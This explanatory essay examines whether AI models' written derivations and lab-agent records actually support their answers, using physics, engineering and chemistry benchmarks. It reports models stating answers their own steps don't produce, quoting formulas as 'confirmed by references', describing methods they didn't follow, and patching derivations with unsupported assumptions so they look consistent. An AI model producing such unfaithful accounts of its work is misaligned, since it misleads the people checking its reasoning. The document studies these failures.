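The steps of a biological rationale are only loosely connected, so it can start from the wrong mutation and still reach the right disease. In physics, the rationale is usually a derivation, in which each equation should follow from the ones before it. A reader can check whether each step is valid and whether the stated answer follows from the steps.

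Suppose a ball falls from a height h of 20 metres, and gravity g is 10 metres per second squared. It lands after √(2h/g) = 2 seconds. The table shows four ways a model could write this up.

| | Answer follows from the steps | Answer doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | √(2h/g) = √4 = 2, so 2 seconds (right) | √(2h/g) = √4 = 2, so 4 seconds (wrong) |
| **An invalid step** | √(h/g) = √2 = 1.4, so 1.4 seconds (wrong) | 2h/g = 4, so 2 seconds (right) |

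A model that writes 2h/g = 4 and then answers 2 seconds is right, even though its derivation doesn't produce that answer.

### Labelling derivations in quantum field theory

Quantum field theory describes particles and the forces between them. Its calculations are long, and one wrong sign can change the result. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 quantum field theory problems, ranging from hard graduate exercises to easy research questions. Each answer is an exact formula. A program checked whether the model's formula was equivalent to the correct one, and Claude Opus 5 decided the cases that the program couldn't settle. Twelve models scored above 95%, and GPT-6.1 Sol got all 75 right. Llama 3.1 70B scored 41%.

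Claude Opus 5 also read the derivations and gave each response one of three labels:

- *Supported*: the answer follows from the derivation shown.
- *Unsupported*: the model derived one result and stated another, changed a sign without giving a reason, replaced its own value with one from the literature, or made two errors that cancelled out.
- *Too thin to judge*: the model gave a bare answer or quoted a formula without deriving it.

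The published rate is the share of correct answers that were labelled unsupported. It averaged 7.2% across the 39 models. Llama models had rates of roughly 20% to 40%, while several of the strongest models were close to zero. Within a model family, more accurate models usually had lower rates.

One of the unsupported answers came from Llama 4 Maverick. The problem asks for the determinant of a two-by-two matrix, which is

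(4h + c/2) × X − (6h)²,

where h and c are given quantities and the model has to calculate X. It calculated X = 28h² + 8h. It then put 8h² + 4h into the matrix, claiming to have simplified its earlier result, but the two expressions aren't equal. The second one is correct, so the final answer was too. For h = 1 and c = 2, the stated answer gives 24, while the value the model had actually derived would give 144.

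In another problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a quantity called the central charge, which depends on a parameter λ. The last expression in its calculation simplifies to a central charge of 2, whatever the value of λ. The model then wrote that careful sign tracking, "which many references confirm", leads to −12λ² + 12λ − 2. This formula is correct, but the model did not derive it anywhere in the response.

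### Agreement is not cause

Liu and colleagues suggest that models may recall such answers from their training data. The phrase "many references" fits that explanation. But the label only compares two parts of a text, so it can't show where the answer came from.

When a derivation doesn't lead to the stated answer, the model may still have calculated that answer properly in its extended thinking. The researchers switched on extended thinking wherever a model offered it, but many closed models don't show it in full. The derivation in the response may therefore be a summary written afterwards, and the mismatch could be a mistake in that summary.

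The opposite error is harder to detect. If Claude Opus 4.6 had recalled the formula and then written a standard textbook derivation to fit it, the response would still have been labeled "supported". The chemistry model Chem-R was trained on traces of this kind, which another model wrote with access to the answer. So 7.2% is not an estimate of how often models recall answers, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

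Models can also avoid the "unsupported" label by writing less. The judge's instructions allow skipped steps as long as they involve no contradiction, so a model that leaves out the hardest part of a calculation has fewer chances to contradict itself. Liu and colleagues say they exclude responses that are too thin to judge, but they don't report how many they excluded, and their formula divides by all correct answers. Suppose a model has 50 correct answers, of which 5 are unsupported and 20 are too thin. Its unsupported rate is 10% if the total includes the thin answers and 17% if it excludes them.

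The judge, Claude Opus 5, is another weak point. Three experts in quantum field theory checked 60 responses and agreed with 98% of its verdicts about correctness, but with only 73% of its labels for the derivations. If the experts had found 7% of responses unsupported, a judge that called every response supported would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The 7.2% average is therefore very uncertain. The differences between Llama models and the strongest models are more believable because they are large.

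### When a familiar formula replaces the right one

Liu and colleagues don't report the three labels for wrong answers, so we can't tell from their study whether answers with unsupported derivations are more likely to be wrong. But they did sort the wrong answers by cause. One category, *strong-prior errors*, covers responses in which the model follows a familiar textbook result instead of the problem's instructions or its own derivation. These made up 23.4% of the errors by the better-scoring half of the models and 13.4% of the errors by the rest.

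Kimi K3 made such an error on a problem about a conserved charge. It correctly derived

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

where Q and g are quantities defined in the question and e and θ are constants. It then multiplied everything by e, so that the first term would match the usual definition of electric charge. The problem had fixed a different definition, so the answer was wrong.

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 both dropped what they had written and gave a more familiar result instead. The familiar result happened to be right for the central charge and wrong for the conserved charge. Accuracy scoring counts only the second as an error, although a physicist would want to know about both. But not every strong-prior error contains a correct derivation, because the category also includes responses that used the wrong convention from the start.

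### Scoring the steps separately

A derivation can also be consistent throughout and still be wrong. To find out where models go wrong, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) scored the answer and the steps separately in *PHYSELITE*. They collected 11,586 problems, most with diagrams, from materials used to train students for physics Olympiads, and tested 18 models. Newer models have since replaced the ones at the top of their ranking.

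Three language-model judges each divided a response into its main steps and graded every step:

- 1 means the step is physically and mathematically correct.
- 0.5 means the idea is right, but there is a small slip, a missing condition or an incomplete calculation.
- 0 means the step is physically wrong, mathematically invalid or irrelevant.

The *process score* is the average grade, multiplied by 100 in the table below. The judges graded each model's own derivation and didn't require it to follow the reference solution, because many physics problems have several valid solutions.

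In one problem, a graph shows how much light passes through a thin film at different frequencies, and the task is to find the film's thickness d. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly derived

d = c / (2n Δν),

where c is the speed of light, n describes how strongly the film bends light, and Δν is the spacing between peaks on the graph. It then misread the spacing as 10 terahertz instead of about 2.35, and got 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50. Its five steps received 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.70. The answer follows from the steps, so a test of agreement alone would find nothing wrong.

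Xu and colleagues don't report how often right answers came with faulty steps or how often wrong answers came with mostly sound ones, but their totals set some limits. The last column of the table assumes that every correct answer had a perfect process score, which gives the lowest possible average for the other answers.

| | Correct answers | Process score, all answers | Lowest possible process score, other answers |
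|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 42.6 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.5% | 20.2 | 14 |
| Olympiad-trained students | 48.5% | 65.2 | 32 |

So the answers that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong still earned at least 30% of the available credit for their steps, though most of those steps may have been unsound. In a sample of 100 of the model's wrong answers, about two thirds of the failures came from misreading the problem, choosing the wrong physical law or misjudging the geometry. Algebra errors accounted for 18%. Failures in which only the last step was wrong were much less common, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 7.8%.

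Grok 4.2 answered 33.7% of problems correctly but fully completed only 21.8%, which is the best clue about the derivations behind correct answers. If "fully completed" means every step scored 1, at least 35% of its correct answers included a step that did not score 1.

Some of those steps may have been fine. In a problem about two balls exchanging heat, GPT-5.2 gave 0.5 out of 1 to a correct entropy calculation because the response hadn't explained the reasoning behind a standard formula. A human expert gave the same step a 1. Across 800 responses graded by experts, the judges' average score differed from the experts' by 0.06 in mechanics and 0.13 in optics.

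Wrong answers can also fail to follow from their own steps. In one published example, the task was to calculate the energy needed to free an electron from a material, which is 2.9 electronvolts. Claude Opus 4.6 used the right method but read the radius of the electron's path as 18 metres instead of 18 centimetres. With that radius, the electron would have about 1,800 times as much energy as the light that freed it, so subtracting the electron's energy from the light's would give a large negative number. The model instead answered 1.3 electronvolts, a plausible value that its steps can't produce.

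Some benchmarks combine the scores for final answers and derivations, so their totals don't show how often a right answer had faulty steps. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), for example, turned 100 recent *Physical Review Letters* papers into research tasks and awarded points for both final answers and intermediate results. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. In many of its failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly corrected itself and introduced unsupported assumptions to keep its derivation superficially consistent, so the derivation could pass a consistency check.

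### Checking derivations by program

A program can avoid some of the judges' mistakes if it has every intermediate value in advance. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to engineering problems, which use the same kind of derivation as physics. Experts wrote 150 templates in Python. Each template picks realistic numbers, generates a question and calculates the answer and every intermediate value.

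The values that appear in this reference solution but not in the question are called *milestones*. The program looks for each of them in the model's response, accepting differences of up to 0.5%, and a language-model judge looks for any that the program can't find. Milestone coverage is then

coverage = (milestones found in the response) / (all milestones).

A separate check recalculates the arithmetic shown in the response. Both checks have blind spots, which one of the templates can illustrate. It asks for the peak flow of rainwater from an area of land, using the formula

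flow = C × i × A / 360,

where C is the share of rain that runs off, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and A is the area in hectares. Suppose 90 millimetres of rain per hour falls on 8 hectares with C = 0.4 and 4 hectares with C = 0.7. The reference solution adds the areas (12 hectares), finds the average runoff share (0.5), and gets a flow of 0.5 × 90 × 12 / 360 = 1.5 cubic metres per second.

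A model could instead calculate the flow from each piece of land, 0.8 and 0.7, and add them to get 1.5. This method is equally valid, but the response never states the total area or the average runoff share, so it contains only one of the three milestones and its coverage is one third. The judge can mark a missing milestone as unnecessary, but Gull and colleagues give no credit for milestones marked this way, because the judge also did this for values that the model should have stated. They therefore treat coverage as a measure of how closely a response follows the reference solution rather than how sound it is.

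Suppose a model writes that the flow gets smaller as the area gets larger, and then calculates 0.5 × 90 × 12 / 360 = 1.5. The rule is false, but every number is right, so the response passes the checks on the answer, the milestones and the arithmetic. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in responses with correct answers, and the automatic checks didn't flag any of them. Four language-model judges each marked at most about a third as errors. An engineer who reused the false rule on another site could make a serious mistake.

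### Right and wrong answers in engineering

Gull and colleagues tested eleven models on 15 versions of each template. The answer score in the table gives half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Answer score | Correct answers with flagged arithmetic | Calculations checked per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
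| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate, but far more of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers contain flagged arithmetic. Part of the gap may come from how much arithmetic each model shows, since calculations that a model skips can't be flagged. Similarly, a model can't contradict a step that it leaves out of a physics derivation.

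The flags are usually right. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 they could decide on. But in a separate set of responses graded by experts, the arithmetic check and a judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps in correct answers.

Wrong answers often contained much of the reference solution. Those from the four lowest-scoring models contained 46% to 59% of the milestones on average, while chance matches would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of these models' wrong answers contained every milestone. Some may have been marked wrong only because of rounding, since the program allows less error in the final answer than in the milestones.

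Coverage was much higher across all of these models' responses, at 81% to 89%. But the final answer is usually a milestone itself, so a wrong answer normally loses credit automatically, and the difference doesn't show that engineers could use coverage to spot wrong answers. Engineers with a new problem also don't have a reference solution to compare the response with.

### Changing the problem to expose recall

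Even if a model recalls a famous formula, it can't recall the answer to a problem with new numbers, so EngTrace generates new numbers for every question. In 92 of the 150 templates, the numbers or conditions can also change the steps needed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved all 15 versions of 90% of the templates, and gpt-oss-20b did so for 31%. Failing some versions doesn't prove that a model recalled the others, because experts found that most of the wrong answers they read came from calculation slips.

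Gull and colleagues also reworded 275 questions without changing the numbers, units or symbols. No model's score changed significantly, which suggests that the models weren't relying on memorised wording. They could still have memorised the method, as engineers also do.

The physics studies offer less evidence. Liu and colleagues adapted textbook problems to make the answers harder to look up, but didn't compare results on the two versions. Xu and colleagues found that most models did worse on medium problems than on hard ones, while the students' scores fell steadily with difficulty. They think developers trained the models on competition problems that resemble the hard ones, which would explain the pattern, but they didn't test this by altering the problems.

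Such a test could be based on Kimi K3's mistake. The problem defines the charge through a particular transformation. If a researcher doubles that transformation, the correct answer doubles to 2Q/e + θeg/4π², while the textbook formula stays the same. Only a model that works from the problem, rather than recalling the textbook result, should then change its answer.

Even a model that passes might not have used the derivation it wrote. A researcher can test this by editing a value in the derivation and, as with the heparin dose, working out beforehand which answer should follow. In the determinant problem with h = 1 and c = 2, a model that uses its written value of X should answer 144 when X is changed to 36. If it still answers 24, it didn't calculate that answer from the written X.

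## Laboratory agents: do conclusions follow the results obtained?

A physics problem comes with the information needed to solve it, but in a laboratory someone has to collect the evidence first. An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as an instrument, a simulation or a database. It requests an experiment, reads the result, chooses the next step and eventually states a conclusion. The software records every request and result, so an auditor can see what evidence the agent had at each point.

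In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

In one task, the agent has to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution. It can add reagents, look for colour changes or solids, measure acidity, or hold a sample in a flame. A program calculates the outcome of each step from the chemistry of the mixture. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has at least 15, some of which react in similar ways. The agent has a limited amount of the solution, so it can't try everything.

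Other tasks include working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, finding the layout of a hidden electrical circuit and operating a real atomic force microscope.

### Labelling the steps

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of the records to study how the agents reached their answers. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports a sample of 619 records, while the study's appendix mentions 626.

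The judge labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a result, an interpretation, a commitment to an answer or the final answer. It then linked related steps, for example when a test addressed a hypothesis, a result contradicted one, or a new hypothesis replaced an old one. Every label and link needed a supporting quotation from the record.

A program then searched the links for patterns. A result counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later step. Overall, 68% of the records contained an ignored result, and in 26% the agent revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence. The table gives the share of each model's records with each pattern, averaged across the tasks.

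| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that the agent never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis that the agent never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% |

A passage in the appendix gives very different figures from the table, with revision after contrary evidence in only 4% of Claude's records and 1% of GPT-4o's. The table fits the overall results better, so the passage may describe an earlier round of labelling.

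### How often did agents keep a contradicted hypothesis?

Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that an agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear. The article describes the 26% as how often agents used contradictory evidence to change their output, but it is a share of all records, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, for example because its first guess was correct.

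The table allows a better estimate. If every contradiction the judge found was either resolved by a revision or left unresolved, at most 41% + 23% = 64% of Claude's records contained a contradiction, so Claude revised a hypothesis in at least 41/64 (also 64%) of those records. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS.

These figures probably make the agents look too good, because the judge was supposed to label only what the text explicitly supported. If an agent received a contrary result and never mentioned the conflict, the judge may not have recorded a contradiction.

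### What counted as ignoring a result

Some ignored results are clear failures. In one record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with 18 carbon atoms, and a tool gave it 20 candidates, including the right one. Claude wrote that it was looking at the list and would focus on a particular kind of candidate. It then tested a molecule with only 16 carbon atoms, which couldn't have been on the list. Someone who read only Claude's description of its method would have thought it was using the tool's result.

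In other cases, it is less certain that the agent ignored the result. A result counts as ignored when the judge records no link, so the figure rises whenever the judge misses one. The judge was told to leave out any link it was unsure about. It also read each record in windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later. Every tool response counted as evidence, so some of the ignored results may have been routine messages that needed no interpretation.

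Three experts reviewed a sample of 25 records and agreed with 95.7% of the judge's annotations. But they seem to have marked existing labels and links as correct or incorrect, which wouldn't show how many links the judge missed.

The judge could also miss an agent's unstated change of mind. While setting up a simulation of silicon, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file it needed. Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a belief that the agent never revised. But in the printed record, the agent later ran the simulation with a file inside that folder, so it seems to have corrected the mistake without saying so.

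### Successful and failed runs

Ríos-García and colleagues don't compare the patterns in successful and failed runs, so we don't know whether wrong answers are more common when a model ignores a result. The closest evidence is a comparison between models on the easiest version of the unknown solution task, where Claude succeeded in 60% of runs, GPT-OSS in 16% and GPT-4o in 6%. All three used the same software as in the labelled records. Claude revised its hypotheses most often, but it also had the highest share of records with an ignored result.

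Claude may have ignored evidence more often because it collected more of it. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, and a single unused result was enough to mark a whole record as ignoring evidence. The share of results each agent used would be a fairer measure, and researchers could calculate it separately for right and wrong answers.

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a smaller study, describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of the 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of the 8 with two other models, the agent got a result that looked right, but its reasoning was incorrect and failed when conditions changed. There were too few attempts to compare the models.

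Agents can also respond well to failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a research system that was testing a way to detect attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. When the first experiments failed, the system switched to investigating why, which led to its main finding. This is a single successful project in machine learning, so it shows that agents can change direction in this way but not how often they do.

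### Starting from another agent's record

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested how much an agent depends on what is already in its record. They replayed part of a run, including its tool calls, and let a new agent continue from there, using both successful and failed runs.

On the unknown solution and spectra tasks, giving the agent the first one or two steps of a successful run helped little. Its success rate rose sharply only when it received all but the last one or two steps. When it received that much of a failed run instead, its success rate fell to 12% or less.

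This replay resembles replacing a model's reasoning trace, and it shows that the earlier record strongly affects the conclusion. But the record contained both the experimental results and the previous agent's interpretation of them. The new agent may have failed because the results were bad or because it relied on a bad interpretation. Researchers could separate these causes by replaying the results without the interpretation.

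### Changing the model or the software

A *scaffold* is the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. The study compared two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as ordinary text with special tags. In the other, the model uses its developer's built-in format for tool requests.

In the researchers' statistical analysis, differences between models accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning.

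Despite the 1.5% figure, changing the scaffold sometimes had a very large effect. When GPT-OSS switched from ReAct to the built-in format, its success rate rose from 0% to 100% at building a catalyst surface and from 5% to 78% on the easiest chemical synthesis tasks. Formatting errors probably explain much of the improvement, since 41% of GPT-OSS's records contained malformed responses. The analysis estimated one average scaffold effect for all three models, so it couldn't capture a benefit mostly limited to one.

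The study also left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those that plan ahead or have several agents check each other's work. It therefore gives good evidence that switching between two basic scaffolds doesn't make an agent reason well, but it doesn't rule out that other software could help.

### A true number with a false interpretation

An agent can also use a result but misunderstand it. In *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2026) describe a case from an early version of their system, which studies how changes to single DNA letters affect *transcription factors*. These are proteins that bind to DNA and help turn genes on or off.

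For each transcription factor, a specialised model estimates the probability that it binds to the original DNA and to the variant. For the protein SP1, the probability fell from 0.007 for the original DNA to 0.0009 for the variant. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, then wrote that SP1 showed "a gain in binding with log_odds_ratio of 3.02".

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The log-odds ratio compares the odds for the two versions of the DNA:

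log₂ [(0.007/0.993) / (0.0009/0.9991)] = log₂ 7.83 ≈ 2.97.

This is close enough to 3.02 for rounding to explain the gap. But the original DNA is in the numerator, so a positive number means that the variant has *lower* odds of binding. If anything, the result suggests a loss of binding. With the variant in the numerator, the answer would be −2.97.

Dutta and colleagues don't mention the direction. They object that both probabilities are far below 0.5, their system's threshold for binding, so no binding was gained or lost. The ratio is large only because it compares two tiny numbers. A rise from 50% to 89% would have a log-odds ratio of the same size, but that change could matter a great deal.

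So the number was probably correct, and the report would have passed a check of whether it quoted its evidence accurately. Qwen cited the evidence it was given but drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. This failure differs from that of BioReason, whose answers barely benefited from the DNA it received.

### Limiting what the report can claim

In ARGUS, the finished system, ordinary code replaces the language model in interpreting the results. The code applies the 0.5 threshold and reports a gain or loss only if one probability is at or above the threshold and the other is below it. With the SP1 numbers above, the label would be "no confident binding".

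The system then looks for separate evidence in up to three places: a database of binding experiments, a library of the DNA patterns that each protein prefers, and a map of regions that control genes. It uses fixed rules to interpret each finding. Only direct experimental evidence can confirm or overturn a prediction. The language model writes the report from the labelled findings and a marker that shows whether it may claim experimental support.

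Dutta and colleagues tried this on five predictions. The table shows the four that concern the same cancer-related variant.

| Protein | Predicted effect of the variant | Separate evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOXA1 | No change in strong binding | 15 experiments found a difference | Prediction probably missed a real effect |
| KLF6 | Stronger binding | No experiments; the DNA pattern suggests weaker binding | No conclusion |
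| RAD21 | No change in strong binding | 5 experiments found no significant difference | No conclusion |
| SP1 | No change in strong binding | No experiments | No conclusion |

The fifth prediction, about a variant elsewhere, also ended without a conclusion. The researchers repeated all five with Claude Sonnet 4.6 choosing which evidence to look up. The verdicts were unsurprisingly the same, since the same rules produced them, but Claude made 9 searches instead of 13. It skipped the map of control regions, which couldn't have settled any of these questions.

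Five cases show how ARGUS works but are too few to show how often it is right. Dutta and colleagues also haven't evaluated the final reports, although the original mistake was in a report. The language model can't change a verdict, but it could still misreport one.

The rules can be wrong too, since they count a change from 0.49 to 0.51 as a gain but not a change from 0.05 to 0.45. The probabilities they use may also be wrong. In the table, SP1 binds strongly to both versions, with a probability of 0.9995 for each, but in the early example its probabilities for the same variant were close to zero. Dutta and colleagues don't explain the difference. If one pair of numbers is wrong, the rules would have produced a wrong label from it.

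### Ignoring a result or discounting it

A good scientist doesn't abandon a hypothesis after every contrary result, because some results are wrong. How far confidence should fall depends on how reliable the test is.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a solution contains copper, which turns a flame green, and the flame test shows no green. By Bayes' rule, the chance of copper is now

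P(no green | copper) / [P(no green | copper) + P(no green | no copper)].

If the test misses copper 5% of the time and correctly shows no green in 95% of samples without copper, a result of no green lowers the chance of copper from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95) = 5%. An agent that still reports copper has ignored the result. But if the solution is so dilute that the test misses copper 70% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%, and an agent could reasonably keep the hypothesis and run a better test. In the labelled records, both agents might appear to have failed to revise a belief.

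One published record shows how an expert could tell the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows signals from the molecule's hydrogen atoms. It proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens at position 1.46, while the real spectrum had one from three hydrogens at 1.43. Claude wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester, but then gave the ester it had proposed as its final answer, explaining that simulations are approximate.

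Claude's reason for discounting the result could explain the small difference in position, but not the number of hydrogens, which was the part that mattered. An isopropyl group always has six hydrogens of this kind, however accurate the simulation is.

To make this distinction across hundreds of records, annotators would need to note several things about each result:

- what the agent expected before it ran the test
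- how often the test gives a wrong result, based on repeated measurements
- how strongly the result should count for or against each hypothesis
- what reason the agent gave for discounting it, and whether that reason explains the discrepancy
- whether the agent repeated the test or tried another one.

The experts should do this without knowing whether the final answer was right. They may still disagree about how much a result should count, as ClinGen's curators can when they assess genetic evidence.

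Agents could supply some of this information as they work. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a system in which an agent records its confidence in each hypothesis and attaches results as evidence. In one example, an agent's confidence in a hypothesis fell from 0.50 to 0.14. By Bayes' rule, that drop is justified if the evidence was about six times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true (0.86/0.14), and an expert could check whether it was. But the recorded confidence may not be faithful, and in one run with a weaker model, the agent dropped all three of its hypotheses without attaching any of its results to them.

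Changing the result is a more direct test. A researcher could return to the point just before Claude saw the real spectrum, change the signal from three hydrogens to six, and let Claude continue, running the original and changed versions many times each. If Claude proposes the isopropyl ester equally often in both, the number of hydrogens isn't affecting its answer, whatever it writes about simulation error.
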